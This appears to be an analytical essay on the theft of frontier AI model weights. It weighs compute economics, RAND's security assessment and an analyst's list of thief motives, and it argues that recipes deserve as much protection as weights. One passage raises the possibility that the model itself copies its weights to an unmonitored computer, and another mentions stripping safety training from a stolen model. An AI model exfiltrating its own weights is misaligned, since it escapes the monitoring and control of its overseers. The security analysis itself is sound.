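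Doubling the interval between releases suggests that Moonshot expects about half as much compute in any given period. In the illustration, halving a developer's compute from 1 to 0.5 turns a tie into a 40% lead for the warm start (1.75 against 1.25). A chip shortage therefore makes warm starts more attractive, but Moonshot can start from its own weights, and K3.1 Pro is only about three months behind the frontier. Z.AI seems to have done this already. With its 3-trillion-parameter model delayed, it released GLM-5.4, which The Business Times describes as built on an existing 750-billion-parameter model.

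Developers with little compute and no strong model of their own would therefore gain most from a theft, but few of them could carry one out. RAND assessed 38 ways of stealing weights, and several are probably feasible only for the best-resourced attackers, which are mostly states. Some states are much stronger at hacking than at AI. RAND cites an estimate that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations. But a state without a large AI industry would lack engineers who had managed a big training run, and Cursor's experience suggests that learning to manage one takes a long time.

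### What security writers expect thieves to want

RAND argues for protecting weights mainly because attackers could run a stolen model without restrictions or monitoring. Its 2024 report put the cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens. This danger doesn't depend on whether the weights are useful for training a new model, so an owner has equally good reason to protect a model with an ageing design, as long as it can still do harm.

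Banerjee goes through the possible motives one by one. He thinks thieves might:

- remove the safety training and use the model for surveillance or weapons development
- sell it to another country
- publish it for ideological reasons
- get hold of a model before its release

The thief might even be the model itself, copying its weights to a computer that nobody monitors. He doubts that anyone would make money by selling access to a stolen model, because the original company could offer the same service for less. He is also lukewarm about sales to other states. A buyer might pay more than $100 million, but frontier weights aren't worth much extra if free ones are only a couple of months behind.

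Banerjee's list doesn't include seeding a new training run. The arithmetic above mostly supports leaving it out, since thieves with little compute can barely improve the stolen model and those with plenty do better training from scratch. The exception is a thief with between roughly a third as much compute as the owner and about the same amount, and this range depends on the invented value of βP.

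Banerjee and RAND agree that the recipe is at least as exposed as the weights. Banerjee expects that attackers who can steal the weights have probably stolen many of the algorithmic secrets too, and RAND points out that an architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorize and take with them. In the formula, stolen weights add A once, while a stolen recipe multiplies the effective compute of everything the thief trains afterwards. Suppose the owner's recipe is 2.5 times as efficient as the thief's. Measured in compute used with the thief's own recipe, the weights are worth 2.5 times what the owner spent, and the better recipe adds 1.5 times whatever compute the thief has. The recipe is therefore worth more than the weights once the thief has about 1.7 times the owner's compute. An owner worried about a well-funded rival should guard the recipe at least as closely as the checkpoint.

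Banerjee sees the most value in an unreleased model that speeds up AI research. His example is a future GPT-8 that makes researchers five times as productive, which could let a lagging country overtake the leaders. Barnett notes a related gap in his own model, which treats better recipes as coming from outside. If AI systems help find those recipes, a stronger one now would speed up later progress. A thief who used the stolen model this way would raise P in the formula, which would improve their later runs but make the stolen weights less useful as a starting point.
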